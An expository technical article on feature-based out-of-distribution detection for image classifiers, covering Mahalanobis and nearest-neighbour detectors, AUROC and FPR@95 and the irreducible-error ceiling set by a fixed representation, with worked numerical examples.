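# Irreducible error in feature-based out-of-distribution detection: what an oracle classifier's ceiling shows and how to estimate it

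## How detectors use a classifier's features to spot unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input comes from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, so a network with only the classes "cat" and "dog" will label an airplane as one of the two, perhaps with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the classifier and scores how unfamiliar each input is. When the score passes a threshold, the system can refer the input to a person, switch to a safe state or withhold its answer.

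An input from the training distribution is an in-distribution (ID) input. An input from any other distribution is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier.

### New classes and new appearances

Under semantic shift, the test images belong to classes absent from training. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines this as the training and test sets having no classes in common. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same and the distribution of images, $p(x)$, changes, but the relation between an image and its label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. For the cat–dog classifier, a horse is an example of semantic shift and a blurred dog is an example of covariate shift. Most benchmarks test for new classes, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, counts the blurred dog as ID because the correct label is still "dog".

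The two shifts tend to occur together, because images of new classes often come from another collection with its own subjects and style. This makes detection scores hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, on photographs of new classes and artistic renditions of familiar ones. After matching the two groups for visual distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k image, they found that modern detectors responded more strongly to the art than to the new classes.

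Where semantic shift begins also depends on the list of classes. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask whether a sketch of a dog, or a dog of an unseen breed, should count as an outlier for a classifier with the class "dog". Their answer depends on what the network had to distinguish in training. ImageNet-1k has 126 dog classes by their count, so an unseen breed is a fair test there. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, puts all dogs in one class, so training on it doesn't require a network to represent breed.

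### From image to score

A deep classifier consists of an encoder followed by a classification layer (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*). The encoder turns the image into a vector, which has 1,024 entries in one common network. This mapping is called the representation, and the entries of the vector are called features. They are "penultimate" features because they come from the layer just before the output. The classification layer turns the vector into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

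A post-hoc detector computes its score from the features or outputs of a trained network and uses no outliers for fitting. It is practical because it doesn't require retraining the network. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the best classifiers are often pretrained on huge datasets that are not always public. Retraining them for detection is therefore seldom feasible.

The best-known detector of this kind that works on features is the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of image $x$. Fitting starts by running all $N$ training images through the encoder and averaging the vectors of each class $c$, which has $N_c$ images:

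$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$$

Next comes the spread around those averages. The method subtracts from each training vector the mean of its own class, pools the differences over all classes, and computes a single covariance matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}$$

For a new image, the detector measures the distance to every class mean in units of that spread and keeps the smallest:

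$$s(x) = \min_{c}\,\bigl(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)$$

A large $s(x)$ means that the image lies far from every class. (Many papers flip the sign, so that high scores mean familiar.)

The inverse covariance is the most important part of the Mahalanobis formula, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose one class has its mean at (0, 0) and another at (6, 0), and features within a class have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the first mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/2² = 1 and 2²/0.5² = 16. Both points are further from the second class, at squared distances of 4 and 25, so their scores are 1 and 16. The second point scores higher because features in the first class often vary by two units horizontally but almost never by two units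 vertically. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, describe the same computation as whitening, which means multiplying every vector once by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and then using ordinary Euclidean distance.

The formula assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance. Lee and colleagues reasoned that a softmax classifier may have Gaussian features because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But other feature distributions also produce softmax probabilities, so the features need not be Gaussian. When Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a normality test on the features of each class in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, the test rejected the Gaussian model at the 5% level. The detector returns a score whether or not the assumption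 holds, but the quality of that score may depend on it.

The 2018 version also perturbed each test image slightly and combined distances from several layers, using weights that a regression learned from validation samples. According to Lee and Kang, that regression used outliers as well as ID images, so the full method was not strictly post-hoc in the sense above. Later work mostly uses only the penultimate layer. Müller and Hein rescale every feature vector to unit length before fitting, and *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much the distances to the different classes vary.

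The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues stores the training images' feature vectors, each rescaled to unit length. It scores a new image by the distance from that image's rescaled vector to the *k*-th closest stored vector, with *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10. The detector doesn't use the Gaussian model, so an image in a sparsely populated region gets a high score whatever shape the classes have.

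Maximum softmax probability is older and simpler than either. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured familiarity by the probability of the predicted class, so one minus that probability serves as an outlier score. The probability alone is a poor guide. In their example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The method relies only on outliers tending to get lower values than ID images. The softmax is computed from the features, so this detector is also a function of the features, but it uses only part of the information in them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, observe that features can vary in directions to which the last layer gives no weight, and this variation does not affect the probabilities.

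### Measuring a detector

Papers on out-of-distribution detection often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 is the false positive rate, or the share of outliers the detector accepts, when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports FPR@95.

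Suppose five ID inputs have outlier scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five outliers have scores of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Pairing each outlier with each ID input gives 25 pairs.

| Outlier's score | ID scores below it | ID scores equal to it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 4 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 4 |
| 8 | all five | none | 5 |
| 9 | all five | none | 5 |

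The points add up to 21.5 out of 25, so the AUROC is 0.86. For FPR@95, accepting four of the five ID inputs would cover only 80%, so the threshold has to accept all five, up to the score of 7. It then also accepts the outliers at 4, 5 and 6, so FPR@95 is 60%.

One unusual ID input accounts for most of that 60% FPR@95. If its score were 4.5 instead of 7, FPR@95 would drop to 20%, while AUROC would rise only modestly, to 0.94. FPR@95 changes more because it depends on the most unusual ID inputs and the outliers that score below them, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds.

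Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". Zhang and colleagues use it for outliers, so their FPR@95, read literally, is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. On the toy scores, that would be 40% instead of 60%. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show.

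Averages over several outlier sets can also hide differences between the sets. With one CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR@95 of 57.67% for maximum softmax probability, 37.94% for the Mahalanobis detector and 29.15% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector nevertheless had a lower error than nearest neighbours on three of the five sets. Its average was worse because of its high error on two collections of scenes (67.73% and 83.50%). Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and also found that none was best everywhere.

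### The outlier sets

Most of the evidence on how well features separate ID inputs from outliers comes from networks trained on ImageNet-1k and tested on a handful of outlier sets. Some of these sets use images from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k.

- ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 ImageNet-21K classes, which Yang and colleagues selected by hand to give new classes with as little covariate shift as possible.
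- SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes; it comes from the "Hard" split of Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, who chose classes close to those of ImageNet-1k in ImageNet's tree of concepts.
- NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected each one to make sure that no object from an ImageNet-1k class appears even in the background.
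- Textures has 5,640 web images of surfaces and patterns, which *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) sorts under 47 English adjectives.
- iNaturalist, in this setting, means 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species that Huang and Li picked for *MOS* (2021) to avoid overlap with ImageNet-1k.
- OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied photographs, which Wang and colleagues chose one at a time from a general collection without a list of classes to guide them.

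The last five remain standard: *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses all of them.

Researchers call outliers "near" when they closely resemble the training classes and "far" when they clearly differ from them. OpenOOD puts SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group and Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the far group. Because ImageNet-1k has 1,000 diverse classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to judge nearness by meaning, so they sorted the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" therefore partly means "difficult" for ImageNet-1k, and it would be circular to explain a detector's failure on SSB-hard by calling the set near.

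### A poor rule or uninformative features

Müller and Hein applied the same Mahalanobis formula to two networks and tested both on NINCO. With a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet-1k at 84.5% accuracy, the detector had an FPR@95 of 31.3%. With a SwinV2 network, the FPR@95 was 58.2%, even though that network is the better classifier at 87.1%. The detector therefore accepted more than half of the outliers as familiar.

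The fault could lie in the scoring rule or in the features. The SwinV2 features may separate NINCO from ImageNet-1k along directions to which the Mahalanobis formula gives too little weight. Müller and Hein favor this explanation, and point to feature vectors whose lengths vary far more than the Gaussian model allows. But if the encoder gives many outliers the same vectors as ID images, no function of the features can tell them apart. A failure rate of 58.2% is compatible with both explanations, but the first calls for a new scoring rule and the second for a new representation.

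When a Mahalanobis detector does badly, researchers use an oracle classifier to try to tell whether its formula missed information in the features or the features lacked that information. Li and colleagues freeze the network, compute features for in-distribution (ID) images and for images from one outlier set, and train a second classifier on those features, labelled as ID or outlier. They then measure its AUROC on held-out images. Their oracle is a linear probe, a single linear layer on top of the frozen features. Long and colleagues use the same method to audit benchmarks, training the probe on half of an outlier set and an equal number of ID images. The oracle's held-out AUROC is an estimate of the ceiling, the best AUROC that any rule could reach with those features on that pair of datasets. The oracle is no use as a deployed detector because it needs labelled examples of the outliers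 it is supposed to catch. If it does well where the Mahalanobis detector does badly, the features contained information that the formula missed, but if both do badly, the features themselves may be at fault.

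## Why a fixed representation limits every detector built on it

A toy encoder with three possible outputs shows why a ceiling exists. Its single feature records an image's distance from the nearest class mean as "close", "medium" or "far". Suppose ID inputs and outliers produce these values at the following rates.

| Feature value | Share of ID inputs | Share of outliers | Outlier share divided by ID share |
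|---|---|---|---|
| close | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| medium | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| far | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |

A detector based on this feature alone can only rank the three values from most to least suspicious. Ranking them by distance, as the Mahalanobis detector would, gives an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance because half of the outliers land close to a class mean. The order close, far, medium gives 0.72, and no other order does better, so 0.72 is the ceiling for this feature. A better formula could raise the AUROC from 0.42 to 0.72, but the remaining 0.28 is irreducible error.

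Sorting by the last column of the table gives the best order, and the same rule holds for real features, which are vectors with hundreds of entries.

### The likelihood ratio is the best score

Write $p(z)$ for the probability density of ID feature vectors and $q(z)$ for the density of outlier feature vectors. The likelihood ratio compares the two at a given vector:

$$L(z) = \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

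With a fixed threshold, a detector flags every vector in some region $A$. Its false-alarm rate $P(A)$ is the share of ID inputs it flags, and its detection rate $Q(A)$ is the share of outliers it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that the area under this curve equals the AUROC calculated from pairs of inputs.

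The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents as a fundamental result of decision theory, identifies the best region to flag when the false-alarm rate can be at most $\alpha$. Let $A^*$ be the region where $L(z) > t$, with $t$ chosen so that the region's false-alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$. No region with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ has a higher detection rate than $A^*$.

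To see why, take any rival region $A$ whose false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. Vectors that lie in both regions contribute equally to both detection rates, so only the others matter. Vectors in $A^*$ alone have $q > tp$, and vectors in $A$ alone have $q \le tp$. Hence

$$Q(A^*) - Q(A) \;\ge\; t\,\bigl[P(A^*\setminus A) - P(A\setminus A^*)\bigr] \;=\; t\,\bigl[P(A^*) - P(A)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The proof treats false alarms as a budget. Each flagged vector costs some false alarms and buys some detections, and the likelihood ratio is the number of detections per false alarm. Spending the budget on the highest ratios first buys the most. (When many vectors share the same ratio, as in the toy example, flagging a random fraction of them uses up the rest of the budget.)

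The argument holds for every $\alpha$, so the ROC curve of the likelihood ratio lies on or above that of any other score, as Reid and Williamson point out in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009). The likelihood ratio therefore has the highest possible AUROC, which is the true ceiling, and the lowest possible FPR@95.

Any strictly increasing function of $L$ ranks inputs in the same order and so reaches the same ceiling. According to *Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve* (2021), only such functions do. One of them is the probability that an input with features $z$ is an outlier, when a share $\pi$ of all inputs are outliers:

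$$\Pr(\text{outlier}\mid z) = \frac{\pi L(z)}{\pi L(z) + 1 - \pi}$$

A classifier can serve as an oracle because standard training pushes its output toward this probability, which ranks inputs exactly as $L$ does. The share of outliers in the training set changes the probability but not the order. A vector with $L = 3$ has an outlier probability of 0.75 when half of the examples are outliers and 0.25 when a tenth are, but in both cases it ranks above every vector with a lower ratio.

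A post-hoc detector cannot compute $L$ because it has no outliers for estimating $q$. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) therefore defines the ideal detector by $p$ alone, as one that flags whatever is rare among ID inputs. In the toy example, this rule would treat "close" and "far" as equally suspicious and reach 0.70, slightly below the ceiling.

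### Total variation distance and Bayes error

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two distributions differ. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \,\bigl|\,Q(A) - P(A)\,\bigr|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the toy example, the event "close or far" has the largest difference in probability, covering 80% of outliers and 40% of ID inputs, so TV is 0.4.

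TV directly gives the lowest possible error rate for labelling single inputs as ID or outlier. Suppose the two kinds are equally common. A rule that flags region $A$ wrongly flags a share $P(A)$ of the ID inputs and misses a share $1 - Q(A)$ of the outliers, so its error rate is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[P(A) + 1 - Q(A)\bigr] = \tfrac12\bigl[1 - (Q(A) - P(A))\bigr].$$

The error is smallest when the gap $Q(A) - P(A)$ is largest. This minimum, $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$, is the balanced Bayes error, and it is 0.30 in the toy example. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove this result as Le Cam's lemma in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* and show that flagging every input with $q \ge p$ reaches the minimum.

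TV also limits AUROC. At any threshold, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1. With $x$ for the false-alarm rate, the whole ROC curve therefore lies on or below $\min(x + \mathrm{TV},\, 1)$. The area under that line is

$$\int_0^{1-\mathrm{TV}} (x + \mathrm{TV})\,dx + \mathrm{TV} \;=\; \frac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved this bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* for detectors that distinguish machine-written text from human text. The proof doesn't depend on the data being text, and they note that the bound holds for any two distributions. The idea is older than their paper. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) cites a bound by Shapiro that has the same form but uses another measure of overlap in place of TV.

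The bound can rule out performance targets. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% of machine-written texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

But the bound is usually higher than the true ceiling, because real distributions seldom have the structure needed to reach it. Sadasivan and colleagues reach equality only by constructing a pair of distributions in which a share TV of the outliers falls where ID inputs never do, a share TV of the ID inputs falls where outliers never do, and the remaining parts match exactly. The best detector then misranks an outlier and an ID input only if both come from the matching part, which happens with probability $(1-\mathrm{TV})^2$, and then only half the time.

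Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless treat the bound as the AUROC of the best detector, giving 0.6 for a TV of 0.1. Two normal distributions with unit variance and means 0.25 apart also have a TV of 0.1, but the best detector's AUROC for them is only 0.57. The bound is higher because its formula assumes that the gap between detection and false-alarm rates stays at TV until the detection rate reaches 1. The likelihood ratio does reach this maximum gap, but in general only around the threshold $L = 1$.

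The ROC curve also gives a lower limit on the ceiling. The best ROC curve is concave, and it passes through a point where the gap between the true and false positive rates is TV. Straight lines from that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie on or below the curve. The area under them is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, so the ceiling is at least that high. For the toy example, the lower and upper limits are 0.70 and 0.82, and the true ceiling is 0.72.

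### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number $z$, which follows a Gaussian with mean 0 for ID inputs and mean 2 for outliers, both with variance 1. The log-likelihood ratio of outlier to ID is then $2z - 2$. This increases with $z$, so $z$ itself is an optimal score.

Each quantity follows from the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$:

- The difference between a random outlier's value and a random ID input's value has mean 2 and variance 2. It is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)$, so the true ceiling is 0.921.
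- The best single threshold lies halfway between the means, at 1. It errs on a share $\Phi(-1)$ of each kind, so the balanced Bayes error is 0.159.
- TV is one minus twice the Bayes error, or 0.683.
- The TV bound on AUROC is 0.950, well above the true ceiling.
- Accepting 95% of ID inputs puts the threshold at 1.645, which also accepts 36% of the outliers. No detector that uses this feature can have a lower FPR@95.

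One minus the AUROC ceiling is 0.079, about half of the Bayes error of 0.159. The Bayes error is the share of single inputs that the best rule labels wrongly, while one minus the AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one in-distribution input and one outlier, that the best score puts in the wrong order. Comparing two inputs is easier than judging one, because exactly one of the two is known to be an outlier. Papers on detection usually call the pairwise quantity "irreducible error", so an irreducible error of 8% doesn't mean that the best detector mislabels 8% of images.

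If the balanced Bayes error is $e$, one minus the AUROC ceiling lies between $2e^2$ and $e$. With the values from the previous subsection, that range is 0.050 to 0.159. The Bayes error also depends on how common outliers are. If only one input in a hundred is an outlier, a rule that accepts everything is wrong 1% of the time, but the AUROC ceiling stays at 0.921.

Reid and Williamson report a result by Torgersen that connects the two exactly. Their printed formula leaves out the constants, which can be filled in by imagining a test with two feature vectors, one from each distribution, in random order. The task is to say which is the outlier. The true ceiling is the best possible success rate at this task:

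$$\text{true ceiling} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P \times Q,\; Q \times P)$$

Here $P \times Q$ is the distribution of pairs with the ID vector first, and $Q \times P$ is the distribution with the outlier first. One minus the ceiling is therefore the Bayes error for deciding which vector in a pair is the outlier.

### What an encoder can lose

A detector on the features of an encoder $\phi$ computes $s(\phi(x))$ for some function $s$, and this is itself a function of the image $x$. Every detector on the features is therefore also a detector on the raw image, so the features' ceiling is at most the inputs' ceiling. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that no computation on data can make two sources easier to tell apart.

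The same reasoning applies to each later step. Logits are a function of the penultimate features, so a detector that uses only logits cannot exceed the features' ceiling. Li and colleagues use this to argue that switching to logits won't help when ID and outlier features overlap. Combining features with logits doesn't raise the ceiling either, because both come from the same vector. Rescaling every vector to unit length, as the nearest-neighbour detector does, discards the length, which can lower the ceiling but not raise it. Rescaling may still improve a detector whose formula used the length badly.

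A two-dimensional version of the Gaussian example shows how an encoder can lower the ceiling. Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outliers have a mean 2 units higher in both. The two means are then $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ apart, and the ceiling for the inputs is 0.977. An encoder that keeps only $x_1$ reduces the distance to 2 and the ceiling to 0.921.

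| What the encoder keeps | Distance between means | True ceiling | Balanced Bayes error | Lowest possible FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both measurements | 2.83 | 0.977 | 0.079 | 12% |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 0.921 | 0.159 | 36% |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ | 2.83 | 0.977 | 0.079 | 12% |
| $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% |

The last three encoders each compress two numbers into one, but their ceilings are very different, so the number of features alone is a poor guide to the ceiling. The sum keeps all the information that matters for this task, because the likelihood ratio depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ only through their sum, while the difference keeps none of it. An encoder can therefore discard most of an image without lowering the ceiling, provided that the likelihood ratio can still be computed from what remains.

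### Where the limit stops

The limit applies to one input at a time, one representation and one outlier distribution. Changing any of these conditions changes the ceiling.

Several inputs from the same source can be much easier to classify than one. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a social media account run by either a person or a bot. The distributions of single human and bot posts may overlap almost completely, but if the posts are independent, the TV between collections of $n$ posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The weak Gaussian feature with means 0.25 apart has a ceiling of 0.57 for one input and 0.96 for the average of 100 independent inputs from one source.

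Sadasivan and colleagues object that this setting is often unrealistic. Sentences in one document depend on each other, and a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays just to run a detector. Similarly, successive frames from one camera are far from independent, and a single strange object among ordinary ones provides no batch to average over. Batches can help show that a whole data source has changed, but they don't help decide whether to trust the classifier on one particular image.

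A detector can also use information that the penultimate features don't contain. Those features can be computed from any earlier complete layer, so each earlier layer has a ceiling at least as high. The original Mahalanobis method combined several layers, so the penultimate layer's ceiling didn't limit it. The method also perturbed each image and ran the network again, and the second set of features can depend on image details missing from the first.

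A second encoder can have a very different ceiling. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studied networks trained on narrow collections such as medical or satellite images. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 38.9% on outliers from other domains and 61.8% on unfamiliar classes from the same domain. For a nearest-neighbour detector on the frozen features of DinoV2, a general-purpose pretrained encoder, the corresponding rates were 0.9% and 79.7%. These results depend on the detectors used, so they don't measure the ceilings, but they show why the paper proposes a two-stage detector that checks the domain with DinoV2 and then looks for new classes with the classifier's own features. The ceiling for both feature vectors together is at least as high as for either one alone.

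The ceiling also depends on the outlier distribution. Suppose again that ID inputs have mean 0 and unit variance, and that one outlier set has mean 2 and another has mean −2. Each set alone has a ceiling of 0.921, but reaching it requires scoring high values as more suspicious for the first set and low values as more suspicious for the second. If a detector faces an equal mixture of both, the best score is the distance from 0, and the ceiling is 0.855. Averaging the ceilings of separate outlier sets can therefore overstate what any single detector could achieve across them, even one designed with full knowledge of every set.

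### From the ceiling to a trained oracle

Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ for the features of a real network, so nobody can compute the likelihood ratio directly. Researchers train an oracle classifier instead. Define its population score as the AUROC it would have on an unlimited supply of fresh inputs. The oracle is one more function of the features, so the same limit applies to it:

$$\text{oracle's population score} \;\le\; \text{ceiling of the features} \;\le\; \text{ceiling of the inputs}$$

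A post-hoc detector's population score also cannot exceed the features' ceiling. Although an oracle has the advantage of labelled outliers, a detector could in principle outscore it, because a Mahalanobis detector can represent some curved boundaries that a linear-probe oracle cannot. The detector's score would then be the better estimate of the ceiling.

An oracle can fall short of the best AUROC the features allow because it has too few training examples, training reached a poor solution, or its form is too simple. A linear probe, for example, cannot adequately separate ID inputs from outliers that differ only in their spread. *Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve* therefore describes training a score for high AUROC as maximizing a lower bound on the best achievable AUROC.

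A practical detector can fall far short of the true ceiling, because the ceiling covers every function of the features, including functions that nobody could find or run. Sadasivan and colleagues discuss a language model that picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator's seed determines the whole text, so the model can produce only a tiny fraction of the texts that true randomness would allow, and a human is very unlikely to write any of them. The TV between the model's texts and human texts is therefore almost 1, and a nearly perfect detector exists in theory. But if the generator is good, any detector that runs in a reasonable time gains almost nothing from this difference.

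Li and colleagues call their linear oracle a "proxy" for the best possible feature-based detector and report one minus its AUROC as irreducible error. But the oracle's population AUROC is only a lower bound on the best detector's, so one minus it is an upper bound on the irreducible error. If the oracle's population AUROC is 0.85, the irreducible error could be anywhere from 0 to 0.15. A high score proves that the features separate the two kinds of input at least that well, but a low score doesn't prove that the features overlap, because the oracle may have missed a difference between them.

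## The view that the classifier has discarded the information

A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what a dog looks like. If the cues it uses to recognise trucks also appear in a photograph of a dog, the dog's feature vector may land among those of trucks, and a detector that uses those features will classify the dog as familiar. Li and colleagues use this example to argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong basis for detecting new ones. They attribute the failure to the network's training, which did not reward preserving the difference between dogs and vehicles, rather than to the difficulty of the task, since the two plainly differ.

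Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) say in *Position*, the version of their argument presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, that this mismatch has "no simple fix". They argue that combining features with logits, enlarging the network and training on example outliers all fail to remove it. If they are right, the true ceiling is low for many outliers, and a better scoring rule cannot help with them. Supporting this claim requires both low oracle scores and an explanation of why ordinary training would remove information that the image plainly contains.

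### The oracle experiment on ImageNet

Li and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet-1k. For each network, they trained a separate linear oracle on each of three outlier sets, ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. They attributed the resulting irreducible error to "indistinguishable features".

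Li and colleagues report that even the oracle could not clearly separate outliers from ID images on the harder outlier sets. They show the scores for these four networks in a bar chart without printing the values. The only value they state in the text is for a much larger network, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, whose irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%. ImageNet-OOD is the most informative of the three sets because its small covariate shift gives an oracle few superficial cues to use.

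The same chart also shows that part of the Mahalanobis detector's error comes from its formula, since restricting the detector to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. Because the oracle is linear, its shortfall may overstate the overlap. The experiment therefore supports only the limited view that lost information accounts for some of the error on difficult outliers.

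### Dogs with the features of cats

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then gave it photographs of dogs. In a plot of the two directions along which the features vary most, the points for dogs lie almost entirely on top of those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

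The network had to separate animals from vehicles, and any cue for "furry, with four legs" is enough to do that. A cue that separates cats from dogs would not help it predict the three labels. But the plot shows only two directions out of hundreds, and Li and colleagues report no oracle score for this network, so the dogs might still differ from the cats along a direction not shown.

Even complete overlap with cats would not by itself push the ceiling down to 0.537. Suppose that the ID test images are one-third airplanes, one-third cats and one-third trucks. Suppose also that dogs get exactly the features of cats, and that cats never overlap with the two vehicle classes. Now pair a random dog with a random ID image. In two-thirds of the pairs the ID image is a vehicle, and an oracle ranks the pair correctly. In the other third it can only guess. The ceiling is therefore

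$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 \approx 0.83.$$

A detector would have to treat every cat as a likely outlier to reach 0.83, which is useless in practice. For dogs against cats alone, the ceiling would be 0.5.

If the outliers exactly copy a share $s$ of the ID images and never resemble the rest, the ceiling is $1 - s/2$. A new class that copied a single ImageNet-1k class would have $s = 0.001$ and a ceiling of 0.9995, although no detector could tell it from the class it copied. This arithmetic favours the view that the classifier has discarded the information, because even an irreducible error of 5% means, in this simple model, that all the outliers coincide with a tenth of the ID images.

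### The Semantic Difference Space

Long and colleagues offer a mechanism for the loss. They start with a linear classifier whose inputs are vectors. The vectors of class $i$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance 1 in every direction. The Semantic Difference Space $S$ contains every direction that one can build from the differences between class means:

$$S = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\mu_2-\mu_3,\;\dots,\;\mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

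They call the directions at right angles to $S$ the covariate space. If the cat mean is at (−2, 0) and the truck mean is at (2, 0), $S$ is the horizontal axis and the covariate space is the vertical axis. The vertical coordinate might be brightness, which varies from image to image but has the same distribution in both classes.

The classes determine both spaces. In Long and colleagues' example, the background of a photograph belongs to the covariate space when the task is to name the object, but not when it is to name the scene. The number of classes also matters, because $k$ class means span at most $k-1$ directions. With two classes, a network is sensitive to only one direction, while the means of a thousand classes could span all 768 features of ViT-B/16, in which case the linear theory predicts no blind direction.

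A classifier ignores the covariate space because a weight on a covariate direction adds noise to the logits and tells the classifier nothing about the label. To show that training removes such weights, Long and colleagues rotate the axes so that each lies either in $S$ or at right angles to it. Let $x_j$ be the coordinate along a covariate axis, $W_{ij}$ its weight in the logit of class $i$, and $p_i(x)$ the predicted probability of that class. The gradient of the training loss is then

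$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(p_i(x),\,x_j\bigr) + \lambda W_{ij}.$$

The second term comes from weight decay, a standard penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. The first term usually has the same sign as the weight, because a positive weight makes $p_i$ rise with $x_j$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so both terms move the weight toward zero. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step multiplies the size of the weight by at most $\sqrt{1-\eta\lambda}$, and the weight eventually vanishes.

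The proof has two assumptions besides the Gaussian classes. The first is that the average predicted probability is the same for every class throughout training. Otherwise a covariate direction with a non-zero mean could act as a constant offset that favours some classes. The second is that the covariance and the weight always have the same sign. A single weight can violate this, but the assumption isn't essential because, for these Gaussian classes, the sum of $W_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_i, x_j)$ over all classes is never negative, so the weights along the axis still shrink as a group.

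Weight decay matters more, because the guaranteed rate of shrinkage depends on it, and without it the proof guarantees no shrinkage. With $\eta$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.01, the values in Long and colleagues' test of the linear theory, halving a weight at the guaranteed rate takes about 14,000 steps.

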